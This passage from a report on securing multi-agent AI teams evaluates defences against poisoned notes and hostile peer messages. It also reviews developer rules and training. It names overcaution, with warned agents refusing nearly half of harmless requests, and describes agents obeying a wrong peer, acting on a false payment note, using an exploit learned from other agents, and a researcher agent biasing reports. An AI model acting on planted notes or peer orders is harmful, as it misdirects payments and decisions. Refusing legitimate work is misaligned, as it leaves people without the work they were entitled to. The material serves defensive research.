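| Long chat histories | 67.8% | 67.3% | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| Using apps | 68.8% | 69.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Common sense | 28.7% | 23.9% | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| Using tools | 84.4% | 83.1% | 32.3% | 56.1% |

G-Safeguard had almost no effect in four of the five cases, which supports the idea that reading messages isn't enough. But the result also depended on the model, since G-Safeguard cut the rate on general knowledge from 51.4% to 8.5% with Qwen3.5, a larger model.

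A team can have a low rate of damage from poisoned notes and still fail most of its tasks. With PIGuard, the damage rate on the app tasks was 0.3%, but teams completed 24.8% of those tasks, about the same as with no defence. With MAPLE-Guard, they completed 95.3%. On long chat histories, teams did better with PIGuard than with MAPLE-Guard (55.4% against 42.3%), and a combination of the two defences reached 69.6%.

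MAPLE-Guard also seems to reduce performance little when nobody is attacking. Across five sets of tasks and two models, it lowered the success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points and raised it in seven of the ten cases. Because it improved results without an attacker, it must be doing something besides stopping attacks, probably finding more useful notes. This may also explain some of its advantage under attack.

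The main weakness of these results is that the software received feedback after each task on whether the answer was right. It raised its trust in the notes the agents had used if the answer was right and lowered it if the answer was wrong. When Xiong and colleagues removed this feedback in a separate test on the app tasks, the success rate fell from 88.4% to 67.7%, and damage from poisoned notes rose from 0.1% to 16.3%.

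A company rarely gets such prompt and reliable feedback. The payment to the false account would look successful until Harlow Paper complained that it hadn't received the money. By then, the software might have rated the false note as more trustworthy.

The benefit was also much smaller in larger teams. With 50 agents, MAPLE-Guard reduced the damage rate only from 24.3% to 21.8%. In the common-sense test, some of the software's risk information came from the experimenters' knowledge of who the attackers were. The attackers generally didn't know about the defence. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that forged records, or notes written to stay below each threshold, might get past MAPLE-Guard.

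### Developers' rules and training

Warnings and filters don't change the model. Developers can also train the model to treat peers' messages differently, and they have published rules that describe the behaviour they want.

Under the ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec, a peer's authority depends largely on how the software delivers its message. The researcher's report has no authority by default if it arrives as a tool output, but the planner should give the same text a user's authority if the software inserts it as a user message. Even a model trained to follow this ranking perfectly can therefore obey the wrong agent if the developer chooses the wrong format.

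Anthropic's constitution instead makes authority depend on which agent is directing the other. Better training on that rule would stop the researcher agent from giving the planner orders, but the planner could still believe the researcher's false note.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the multi-agent tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, even without protection, which is some evidence that models can learn to ignore instructions from peers. However, the attack goals came from a public benchmark, and developers may have trained their models on similar attacks, so new attacks might work better.

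OpenAI plans to train its models to resist hostile messages sent over unverified channels. This addresses a weakness, since its agents had taken assignments from an improvised message board. But agents on that board influenced each other mostly by sharing information, not by giving orders. A model that refused every order from the board could still have read about the way into Hugging Face and decided to use it. The training also wouldn't help against a false note in an approved channel, such as the company's own notes file.

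A good test of this training would send a model the same hostile message through an approved channel and an improvised one, and would include useful information as well as orders. It should also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests from legitimate peers, because otherwise a model that had stopped cooperating would get a perfect score.

### Whether distrust defeats the purpose of a team

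One objection to all these defences is that a team gains little from agents that don't trust each other. The loss can be large, since agents given the warnings in the chemistry lab turned down nearly half of the harmless requests.

The results with planted memories show that more resistance doesn't always mean less cooperation, at least with those models and attacks. A designer can also limit the loss of cooperation by requiring checks only where a mistake would do serious harm. For example, the planner could use the researcher's notes freely to draft a report, while the company requires independent confirmation before any payment to a new account. Label tracking similarly lets agents read outside text but restricts what they can do afterwards.

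Concentrating on risky actions also makes detectors more useful. In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 messages were hostile. Suppose 1,000 of the messages concern bank details, including 50 of the hostile ones. Hostile messages make up 5% of this group, compared with 0.1% of the total. The same detector would flag 47.5 of the 50 hostile messages on average, and 19 of the 950 honest ones, so about 71% of its alarms would be right instead of 4.5%. It would miss the 50 hostile messages about other things, but a person could realistically look into every alarm about bank details.

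This answers the objection well for payments, deleted files and other actions that software can recognise. It works less well when the harm builds up through ordinary decisions. If the researcher slightly exaggerates one supplier's delays in every report, the planner may gradually move the company's business to a competitor without taking any step that looks risky. To catch this, the company would have to spot-check the researcher's routine reports against delivery records, even when nobody has a reason to doubt them.
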